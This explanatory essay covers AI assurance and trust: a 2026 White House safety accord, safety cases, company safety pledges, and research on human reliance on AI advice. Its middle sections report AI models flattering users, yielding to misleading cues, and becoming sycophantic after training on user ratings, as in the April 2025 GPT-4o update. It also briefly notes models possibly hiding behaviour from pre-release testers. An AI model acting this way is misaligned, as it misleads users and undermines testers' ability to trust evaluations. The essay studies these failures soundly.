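President Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agree to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different tests. The board committee is the most promising layer because it hears from the outside auditor as well as the company's own staff, and its members can't easily claim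 later that they weren't informed.

The pledge on embedded evaluators came earlier that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a company could see models before their release and notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. METR's view is that tests before release can't settle whether a model is hiding its behaviour unless the testers have deep access to the developer's systems. This is a good argument for embedding evaluators. But bank supervisors who work for years inside the same bank can come to see things as its staff do, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its offices face a similar pressure. Their reports will be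 more trustworthy if the company can't remove them for an unwelcome finding.

### Safety cases

Audits usually ask whether a company followed a rule. A safety case asks whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety, and the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. The pharmacy could write a short one for its tool that warns about dangerous combinations of medicines (the figures are invented):

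- Claim: no more than about two patients a year will receive a dangerous combination.
- Argument: the pharmacy sees 2,000 dangerous combinations a year. The tool misses at most 1 in 100, which leaves 20. A pharmacist who reviews every prescription catches nine in ten of those, which leaves two.
- Evidence: the tool caught all 300 dangerous combinations in one test, and the pharmacist caught 180 of 200 in another.
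- Assumption: the pharmacist does as well on the combinations that the tool misses as she did in her test.

The assumption is doubtful. A combination obscure enough for the tool to miss may be obscure to her too, and she may read less carefully when the tool has raised no alarm. If she caught only half of the combinations the tool missed, ten patients a year would receive a dangerous combination. The pharmacy could check by planting test prescriptions with the alarm switched off and counting how many she catches.

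Someone with no training in statistics can follow this argument and see where it might fail, which is the kind of evidence O'Neill asks for. A long safety case for a powerful AI model would be much harder to follow, and the company that writes it wants a particular answer. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. An independent adviser had failed to stop them. Readers of a safety case should therefore look for listed hazards that were left unresolved, and ask whether anyone was paid to argue the other side.

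### Promises that the promiser can change

Some of the best-known assurances about AI are promises that companies make about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It now publishes plans for improving safety and regular risk reports instead.

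The reason makes some sense, since a pause by one company does little good if its rivals soon build the same thing. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when competitors are close behind, and the new policy exempts that situation. The change showed that the pledge described what the company intended at the time and was not a firm limit on what it would do.

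Changing the policy openly was still better than keeping the old wording while planning to ignore it, because it let people adjust their trust. On Hawley's account, trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, which can mean not making commitments they may be unable to keep. By that standard, the original pledge was at least as much of a mistake as its removal.

The Illinois bill deals with part of this problem. In the earlier text, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, and one that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer can still lower its standards. Suppose it promises outside testers six weeks with each new model, then cuts this to one week and gives the fast-moving market as its justification. The next auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied with its framework. Anyone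 who reads the audit should first compare the framework with the previous year's.

Buyers can protect themselves better with a contract that the supplier can't change without their agreement. The clinic's contract could require the maker to give 60 days' notice before updating the model or adding a commercial preference, and allow the clinic to leave with a refund if it objects.

### Whether "trustworthy AI" is ethics washing

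Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation uses ethical language to look responsible and avoid real constraints. Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the European guidelines he had helped to write. By his account, he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group removed the term under pressure from industry representatives among its members. Mitja Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, warns that trustworthiness can turn into "a checklist or branding tool". Kara draws on Karoline Reinhardt, who argues that people attach so many good intentions to the word that it becomes too vague to guide anyone. Companies then look for ways to make people want to trust a system, when they should ask whether that trust is warranted.

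Defenders can reply that once a company commits to a public standard, critics can accuse it of breaking that commitment. Official definitions have also shaped law, since several of the expert group's requirements, including human oversight and transparency, reappear as legal duties in the AI Act. Some laws now make empty claims risky. The Illinois bill, for example, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their safety frameworks.

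The reply refutes the claim that the term is always a sham, but it doesn't justify most uses of the label. "Our AI is trustworthy" is too vague for a court or a customer to disprove. A supplier takes a risk by saying "Our tool misses no more than 1 dangerous combination in 100, and this firm tested it in March", because that could be proved false. A buyer who suspects ethics washing can ask the supplier to replace the label with a specific claim like this, and to name a product it delayed, changed or abandoned because of its principles.

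## Recognising trust produced by manner rather than evidence

Most people who use a chatbot judge it by how it answers and never read an audit or a test report. A pleasing manner can raise their trust without making the answers more accurate. This is induced trust, like the trust a good interface produces.

### Fluent and confident answers

Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in people, because someone who knows little about tax law usually hesitates or changes the subject. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so its fluency is much weaker evidence.

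In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. They judged accuracy better when the explanations were worded to match the model's own confidence in each answer.

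### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chatbots on 200 diagnostic cases, each presented in neutral wording, with a misleading cue, and with a misleading cue that sounded authoritative. ChatGPT diagnosed 57.5 per cent of cases correctly with neutral wording, 43.5 per cent with the misleading cue and 28.5 per cent with the authoritative one. Gemini, Grok and Claude showed the same pattern. A dentist who mentions her suspicion and feels reassured when the chatbot agrees may only be hearing her own opinion repeated.

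Personal advice has no answer key, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' responses with the verdicts of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the writer, 11 AI models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Across the study's sets of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

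The flattery is often hard to spot. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. They asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's capability 8 per cent higher and its integrity 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In experiments with written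 scenarios, 50 per cent of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 75 per cent of those who read a critical one. Participants rated both kinds of AI equally objective, according to Stanford University.

Some of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of being condemned. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues report that they told the critical version to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts also had no agreed verdict, so the critical version may sometimes have been wrong. The written scenarios are better evidence on this point, because the forum had already blamed the person in each one. Participants still placed more trust in the reply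 that contradicted the forum, which was the worse advice.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return after one conversation, not whether they came to depend on the AI over months. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* links learners' perception of a tutor as sycophantic to greater dependence and less autonomy, but these are associations, which could arise because students who already rely on a chatbot see it differently.

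### How much an adviser's agreement is worth

An adviser's agreement is evidence that a person is right only if the adviser would have disagreed had the person been wrong. In an invented example, a shop owner is right in half of her disputes with staff. A chatbot agrees with her in 95 of every 100 disputes where she is right and 50 of every 100 where she is wrong. When it agrees, the chance that she is right is 95 ÷ (95 + 50), or about 66 per cent. A frank friend agrees with her in 80 of every 100 disputes where she is right but only 10 of every 100 where she is wrong. When the friend agrees, the chance that she is right is 80 ÷ (80 + 10), or about 89 per cent.

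The chatbot's criticism is much more informative than its praise. It disagrees with her in 5 of every 100 disputes where she is right and 50 where she is wrong, so when it disagrees, she is wrong about 91 per cent of the time. She should take its criticism seriously, even when it is unpleasant to read.

People do not always choose the adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite option. For example, it might advise someone who cared more about friendship than achievement to skip a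 friend's birthday party and prepare for work, arguing that a friendship lasts longer if neither friend is overstretched.

Participants chose this third adviser 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the one that matched both their decision and their reasons, and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may not have seen the third adviser as disagreeing with them.

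The result still suggests another way to induce trust. An adviser that talks about family to someone who values family can make almost any recommendation sound considerate, and Park and colleagues had written confident arguments for both options based on each value. Participants' preference for the third adviser faded when they chose advisers for new tasks. They also became warier as the AI's role grew, refusing all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of choices about which could act for them.

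### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally gave the best-known demonstration of sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

OpenAI said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were favourable.

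Cheng and colleagues' results help explain this. If people rate flattering replies more highly, a model trained on their ratings will tend to flatter, even if its developers don't want it to. A supplier's customer satisfaction figures are therefore poor evidence that its model gives good advice.

### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendly manner affects accuracy. They took real chatbot conversations and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

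The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, with an average increase of 7.4 percentage points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The abstract of Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but none of the averages for the four sets exceeds 8.6, so the 7.4-point average is safer to use. The paper gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

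The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The team trained three models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and these mostly kept their accuracy, so training alone was not the cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

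A buyer who compared only the standard test scores would probably miss the problem. The tests do not match the intended use, because their questions do not include an upset user who has already made up his mind.

The study doesn't show how much of the damage came from kindness itself. The warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to approve of what users said. A model trained to be gentle without validating mistakes might do better. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), stated the effect more firmly in its title. The published title says only that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, which fits the evidence better.

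### Claims of good intentions

Warmth can also mean that someone appears to want what is best for you. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, studied this with a trust game in which 400 Americans each received 10 tokens and could send some to another player. The researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return any amount. The researchers described this player as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who wants what is best for itself.

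People sent the friendly AI 6.32 tokens on average and the selfish one 3.47. They sent the friendly human almost the same amount as the friendly AI (6.31), but they sent the selfish human 4.85, so the description mattered more for the AI. The player's stated skill mattered much less. Players rated 10 out of 10 received 5.56 tokens on average, and those rated 1 out of 10 received 4.89.

People were sensible to care about the other player's intentions, because a skilled but selfish player could keep everything. But a buyer should worry that a single unsupported sentence changed people's trust so much, because any supplier can write that its assistant "wants what's best for you". The stakes were tiny, though, at a penny a token, and people might want better evidence before risking their savings.

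Samson and Zaleskiewicz recommend increasing the perceived warmth of AI so that people trust it more. O'Neill's objection to seeking more trust as such applies here. If the skin clinic's system had said it cared about patients, the doctors might have been slower to notice the £60 cream.

### Human-like presentation

A human-like style seems to matter less than agreement, at least in a short exchange. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read replies in either a warm, chatty style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It slightly changed how flattery affected their view of the AI's integrity, but not of its competence. Making a flattering chatbot sound more like a machine is therefore unlikely to protect its users.

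Labelling a reply as AI-written does not necessarily protect people from flattery. In one experiment, 801 people read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants said they trusted the supposedly human replies more, but flattery changed their judgement about as much in both cases. A source can therefore influence people even when they say they trust it less.

These participants read only one reply, while some people talk to a companion chatbot every day for months. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks that they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as matters to investigate, not as established harms to the population.

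### What people say and what they check

Surveys also show a gap between trust and behaviour. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66 per cent figure does not show how often employees skipped checking, and skipping it may be reasonable for low-stakes tasks such as writing a lunch invitation.

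Software developers similarly reported in a survey published by Sonar in January 2026 that 96 per cent of them did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits when people worry about AI-written code. The 96 per cent also includes any developers who trust the code almost completely.

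A manager therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will check answers carefully. Checking takes time, and a polished answer gives a busy person little reason to do it.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and plays a central part in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Anthropic also asks Claude not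 to tell even white lies.

Endorsement on reflection is not enough for warranted trust, because a person might endorse relying on a bad adviser whose mistakes she has never discovered. When the constitution discusses people's ability to think for themselves, it sets a stricter standard. It accepts that people may depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking every fact, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. This standard is close to Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust. The constitution asks Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI meets it, but gives no measure of success. A model also can't achieve this aim alone, because users need error rates and test results from outside the conversation.

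OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to be honest, to express uncertainty where it matters, and not to flatter users or always agree with them. Models may adapt their tone, but the facts should stay the same however the user phrases the question. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section discouraging behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are useful mainly as promises that outsiders can test, because neither is evidence of how a model behaves. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. In the radiology test, Claude's accuracy fell from 53.5 to 33 per cent when the misleading cue sounded authoritative. Anthropic concedes that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

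### The objection to describing AI as a person

In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that Anthropic describes Claude too much like a person. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional whom people trust to use judgement. They argue that we give professionals discretion partly because they are accountable. A doctor can lose her licence or be sued, but Claude can't. They also worry that saying Claude "decided" something will lead people to overlook the company that built it.

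This is their strongest point, and it resembles Ryan's concern about companies that escape blame. The comparison with a professional would be fairer if Anthropic accepted a professional's liability for Claude's advice. Their argument that Claude only predicts the next word is weaker, because how a system produces its advice doesn't settle how good the advice is.

Wimmer and colleagues also argue that Anthropic's aims conflict, since a warm assistant that people want to return to will tend towards flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' results support this as a risk but don't show that the conflict is unavoidable. The constitution asks for frankness as well as care, and tests are needed to establish whether Claude manages both. The experiments on style give little support to the idea that human-like language is what sways people, though they did not cover long relationships or the lonely and confused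 users who concern Wimmer and colleagues most.

### When warmth is legitimate

Warmth can help people use accurate information. A patient who expects a scolding may not admit that he stopped taking his tablets, and a frightened one may not take in a blunt list of risks. If a patient tells the pharmacy's tool that he has taken a double dose, it can reassure him that he was right to ask, and then tell him clearly to ring a doctor at once. Telling him that he will surely be fine, to avoid upsetting him, could harm him.

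Warmth is legitimate if the facts, the recommendation and the stated certainty would be the same without it. To test this, the pharmacy could ask a plain version and a warm version of the tool the same 200 questions, with a worried remark or a mistaken belief added to half of them. If, to use invented figures, the plain version got 10 wrong and the warm one 24, the warm version would make 7 more mistakes per 100 answers. The pharmacy should then keep the plain version, or ask the supplier for one that is kind without being less accurate.

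Someone who only wants company or comfort has less need of this test. She can chat to an AI about a bad day without relying on its judgement, but she risks misplaced trust if she treats its sympathy as a verdict on who was to blame.

### Signs that trust is induced

A user can look for these signs without any technical knowledge:

- She can't remember the system ever telling her she was wrong. She could look back through her last 20 requests for an opinion and count how often it disagreed.
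- It supports whoever is asking. She can start a new conversation and describe the quarrel from the other person's side. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark in which models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts in 48 per cent of cases.
- Its answer changes when she leaves out her own opinion. It is better to ask the neutral question first, as the radiology test suggests.
- She feels more certain after the conversation but can't name a fact or argument that she didn't have before.
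- A short, plain version of the same answer would not have convinced her.
- Her reasons for trusting it are that it is friendly, quick or well written, and none of them would change if its answers got worse.

Asking for criticism can help. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But a model that criticises on request may be following the user's wishes just as closely as one that flatters, so she should judge the objections on their merits. A system can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. For anything important, she still needs a source independent of the conversation, such as a test result or someone who knows the subject.

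## Measuring whether people rely on AI at the right times

Someone who notices signs of induced trust knows she may be relying on an AI too much, but not how many of her decisions have suffered. Asking people how much they rely on a system is easy, but their answers are a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Their answers explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. Following an AI's advice often is also good only if the advice is right. Researchers therefore record what people decide and compare it with the correct answers.

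### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the usual procedure, a person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Researchers borrowed this procedure from studies of human advisers.

The initial decision matters because a person and an AI can reach the same wrong answer in two ways. The AI may have misled a person who was right at first, or the person may have already been wrong, in which case she would probably have made the mistake without it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference as important for ethics as well as measurement.

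Suppose the contract office from the earlier example tests how well a trainee uses its AI tool. She reads 200 contracts and decides whether each contains a harmful clause. She then sees the tool's answer and decides again. Senior lawyers have already established the correct answers. The table gives the results, which are invented.

| Before she saw the advice | Contracts | What she did next | Right in the end |
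|---|---|---|---|
| She and the tool were both right | 130 | Kept her answer | 130 |
| She and the tool were both wrong | 10 | Kept her answer | 0 |
| Only the tool was right | 40 | Switched in 28 | 28 |
| Only she was right | 20 | Held firm in 12 | 12 |

The trainee alone was right about 150 contracts (75 per cent) and the tool alone about 170 (85 per cent). Together they were also right about 170. Her manager could conclude that the tool raised her accuracy by 10 percentage points, or that the tool would have done just as well without her. Neither conclusion shows how well she used the tool's advice.

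The procedure is somewhat artificial, because in a real office the tool's answer would probably be on the screen when she opened the contract. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions do not begin with an independent human judgement, and that people who make one may stick with it. They therefore study the version in which people see the task and the advice together.

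That version can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, but their equations imply that, in that case, a person is more accurate than the AI only if she overrides it correctly more often than she overrides it wrongly. The trainee ended up disagreeing with the tool about 24 contracts and was right about 12 of them, so she was only as accurate as the tool.

### Agreement and switching

Two common measures do not depend on whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The trainee agreed with the tool from the start on 140 contracts and switched to its answer on 36 more, so her agreement fraction is 176 ÷ 200, or 88 per cent. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Hers is 36 ÷ 60, or 60 per cent.

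A much worse trainee could have the same scores. Suppose she had switched in all 20 cases where only she was right, and in just 16 of the 40 where only the tool was right. She would still have switched 36 times, but been right about only 146 contracts (73 per cent), fewer than if she had never seen the advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, and divide them according to who was right:

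- Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person switches to correct advice, divided by the number of times she was wrong and the advice was right. The trainee's score is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times she keeps her correct answer, divided by the number of times she was right and the advice was wrong. The trainee's score is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's, because if she then keeps that answer, it is unclear whether she is relying on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason. In rare cases, a person rejects an answer that she and the AI had both given. Schemmer and colleagues attribute this to working with the AI rather than relying on it.

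Each score is misleading without the other. Someone who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. If the trainee had switched at random in 60 per cent of disagreements, her scores would have been about 0.60 and 0.40. The two scores add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching. Hers add up to 1.30, which suggests that she had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

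This sum changes how the results of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment should be interpreted. They asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. People who saw its advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of about 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.72.

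People gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (about 28 per cent of the time) almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice (about 30 per cent), so the two scores add up to only about 1.01. Schemmer and colleagues took the higher score, which measures how often people kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But people seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, whether the advice was right or wrong.

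Schemmer and colleagues set no single target score, because the right level depends on the task and on any legal or ethical requirements. For performance, they consider reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The people judging hotel reviews failed this test, and so did the trainee, because her 85 per cent only equalled the tool's score. She would have passed with one more correct answer, so the office would learn more from her two scores than from whether she passed.

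### Little consensus on what to count

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They found 22 that met their criteria and divided them among three views.

Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's advice. Under this view, accepting wrong advice always counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two took the dominance view, which measures how much the AI sways people, for better or worse.

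The choice of view can greatly change the result. The table shows three ways to calculate the trainee's over-reliance and under-reliance. The last uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which divide by the total number of initial disagreements.

| Way of counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, out of all wrong or all correct advice | 18 of 30 (60 per cent) | 12 of 170 (7 per cent) |
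| Out of the cases where only one of them was right, as in Schemmer and colleagues | 8 of 20 (40 per cent) | 12 of 40 (30 per cent) |
| Out of all initial disagreements, as in Raees and Papangelis | 8 of 60 (13 per cent) | 12 of 60 (20 per cent) |

The traditional count of over-reliance is the highest partly because it includes the ten contracts that she and the tool both got wrong. A reader who sees over-reliance of 40 per cent in one study and 13 per cent in another can't tell which group relied on AI more sensibly without checking how each study counted it.

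*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out the odds ratios used in the dominance view. The measure of automation bias divides the odds of abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. For the trainee, this is (8 ÷ 192) ÷ (12 ÷ 188), or about 0.65. A similar ratio for rejecting correct advice is (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (28 ÷ 172), or about 0.39. Both are below 1, which is a good sign, since people keep correct answers more often than they abandon them and accept correct advice more often than they reject it.

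Researchers also use conflicting names for the same behavior. When the trainee replaces her wrong answer with the tool's correct one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance".

Some studies report a single rate of appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the accuracy of the final decisions, which is 85 per cent for the trainee. The rate can rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

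The experiments in the review also differ from ordinary work. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited novices, mostly online workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most treated reliance as fixed, but people may change how they use a system as they get to know it, so the trainee's scores from one afternoon may not describe her work six months later.

### The best she could have done

To score 1 on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the trainee would have to know who was right in every disagreement, which she can't tell from reading the contracts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. This ideal decision-maker knows how often the human and the AI are right in each kind of case, but not who is right in a particular case.

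They define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI's advice when it differs from her own answer:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ own answer)

The trainee's level is 36 ÷ 60, or 0.60. Over-reliance is a level above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-reliance is a level below it.

Suppose that some contracts follow a standard form and others have custom wording, and that the trainee can see which is which. Thirty of the 60 disagreements concern standard contracts, and the tool is right about 27 of them. The other 30 concern custom contracts, and the tool is right about only 13. Guo and colleagues' method then compares four results:

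1. The baseline is the best result from always following the same party. Always following the tool gives 85 per cent.
2. The benchmark is the best result from choosing in each case. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on standard contracts and the trainee's first answer on custom ones. She gets 130 + 27 + 17 = 174 contracts right, or 87 per cent, at a reliance level of 0.50.
3. The best result at the trainee's own reliance level requires following the tool in 36 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would choose all 30 standard contracts and six custom ones. On average, the tool would be right about 2.6 of those six, and the trainee about 13.6 of the remaining 24. The total is 130 + 27 + 2.6 + 13.6 = 173.2, or 86.6 per cent.
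4. The trainee's actual result is 85 per cent.

Using both the trainee and the tool well could therefore have added 2 points to the baseline, but the trainee gained none of them. Following the tool too often accounted for 0.4 points, or 20 per cent of the loss, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it on the wrong contracts accounted for the other 1.6 points, or 80 per cent. They call this discrimination loss, where discrimination means telling cases apart.

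If the trainee's manager told her to trust the tool less, that would address only a fifth of the problem, because she mainly needs to learn which contracts it reads well.

Guo and colleagues measure the loss in results because a person can be far from the ideal reliance level and still do almost as well. The trainee followed the tool six times more than the ideal decision-maker would, but the trainee and the tool were almost equally good on custom contracts, so the extra reliance led to less than one additional wrong contract on average. If they had been equally good, following the tool more often on custom contracts would not have affected the average result.

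The office can also give some mistakes more weight than others. A missed clause that costs £5,000 matters more than a false alarm that takes a lawyer ten minutes to dismiss. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this difference, while relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count every mistake equally.

### Why the measures can disagree

By Schemmer and colleagues' count, the trainee rejected correct advice more often (12 times) than she accepted wrong advice (eight times). Guo and colleagues' method nevertheless shows that she relied on the tool too much.

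The two counts differ because only one uses hindsight. Following the tool whenever it disagrees with her about a standard contract is sensible, even though the tool will be wrong about three of the 30. The hindsight count includes those three as over-reliance, while Guo and colleagues treat them as unavoidable errors of a good policy. Their method is better for judging whether she decided well, and the hindsight count is better for measuring how often she accepted the AI's mistakes.

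Guo and colleagues tried to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would apparently do better if they followed the advice more. Yet researchers often found that most mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. A reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

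In another experiment, run by Lai and Tan with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human opinions. The participants could therefore hardly have achieved complementary performance, however carefully they judged the AI's advice. When a study reports that people "failed to improve on the AI", it helps to check whether improvement was possible.

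A third reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, who had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the advice had more appropriate levels of reliance than those who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at judging when to follow it. Asking for an initial decision can therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, so the trainee's scores may not apply to staff who see the tool's answer as soon as they open a contract.

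### How much the result depends on assumptions

The ideal decision-maker's score depends on which clues the researchers assume she can use. In the example, she can see only whether a contract is standard. If the researchers treated each contract as unique, she could in effect look up who had been right about it. She would then score 95 per cent, at a reliance level of 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. The trainee's unchanged level of 0.60 would now count as under-reliance.

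Guo and colleagues recognise this danger, so they treat the score for unique cases as an upper limit and group similar cases to get a lower score. They used the upper limit for their main reanalyses and report that the lower score supported the same conclusions. An office that uses the method should choose its clues before it sees the results, or it could choose clues that support the verdict it prefers.

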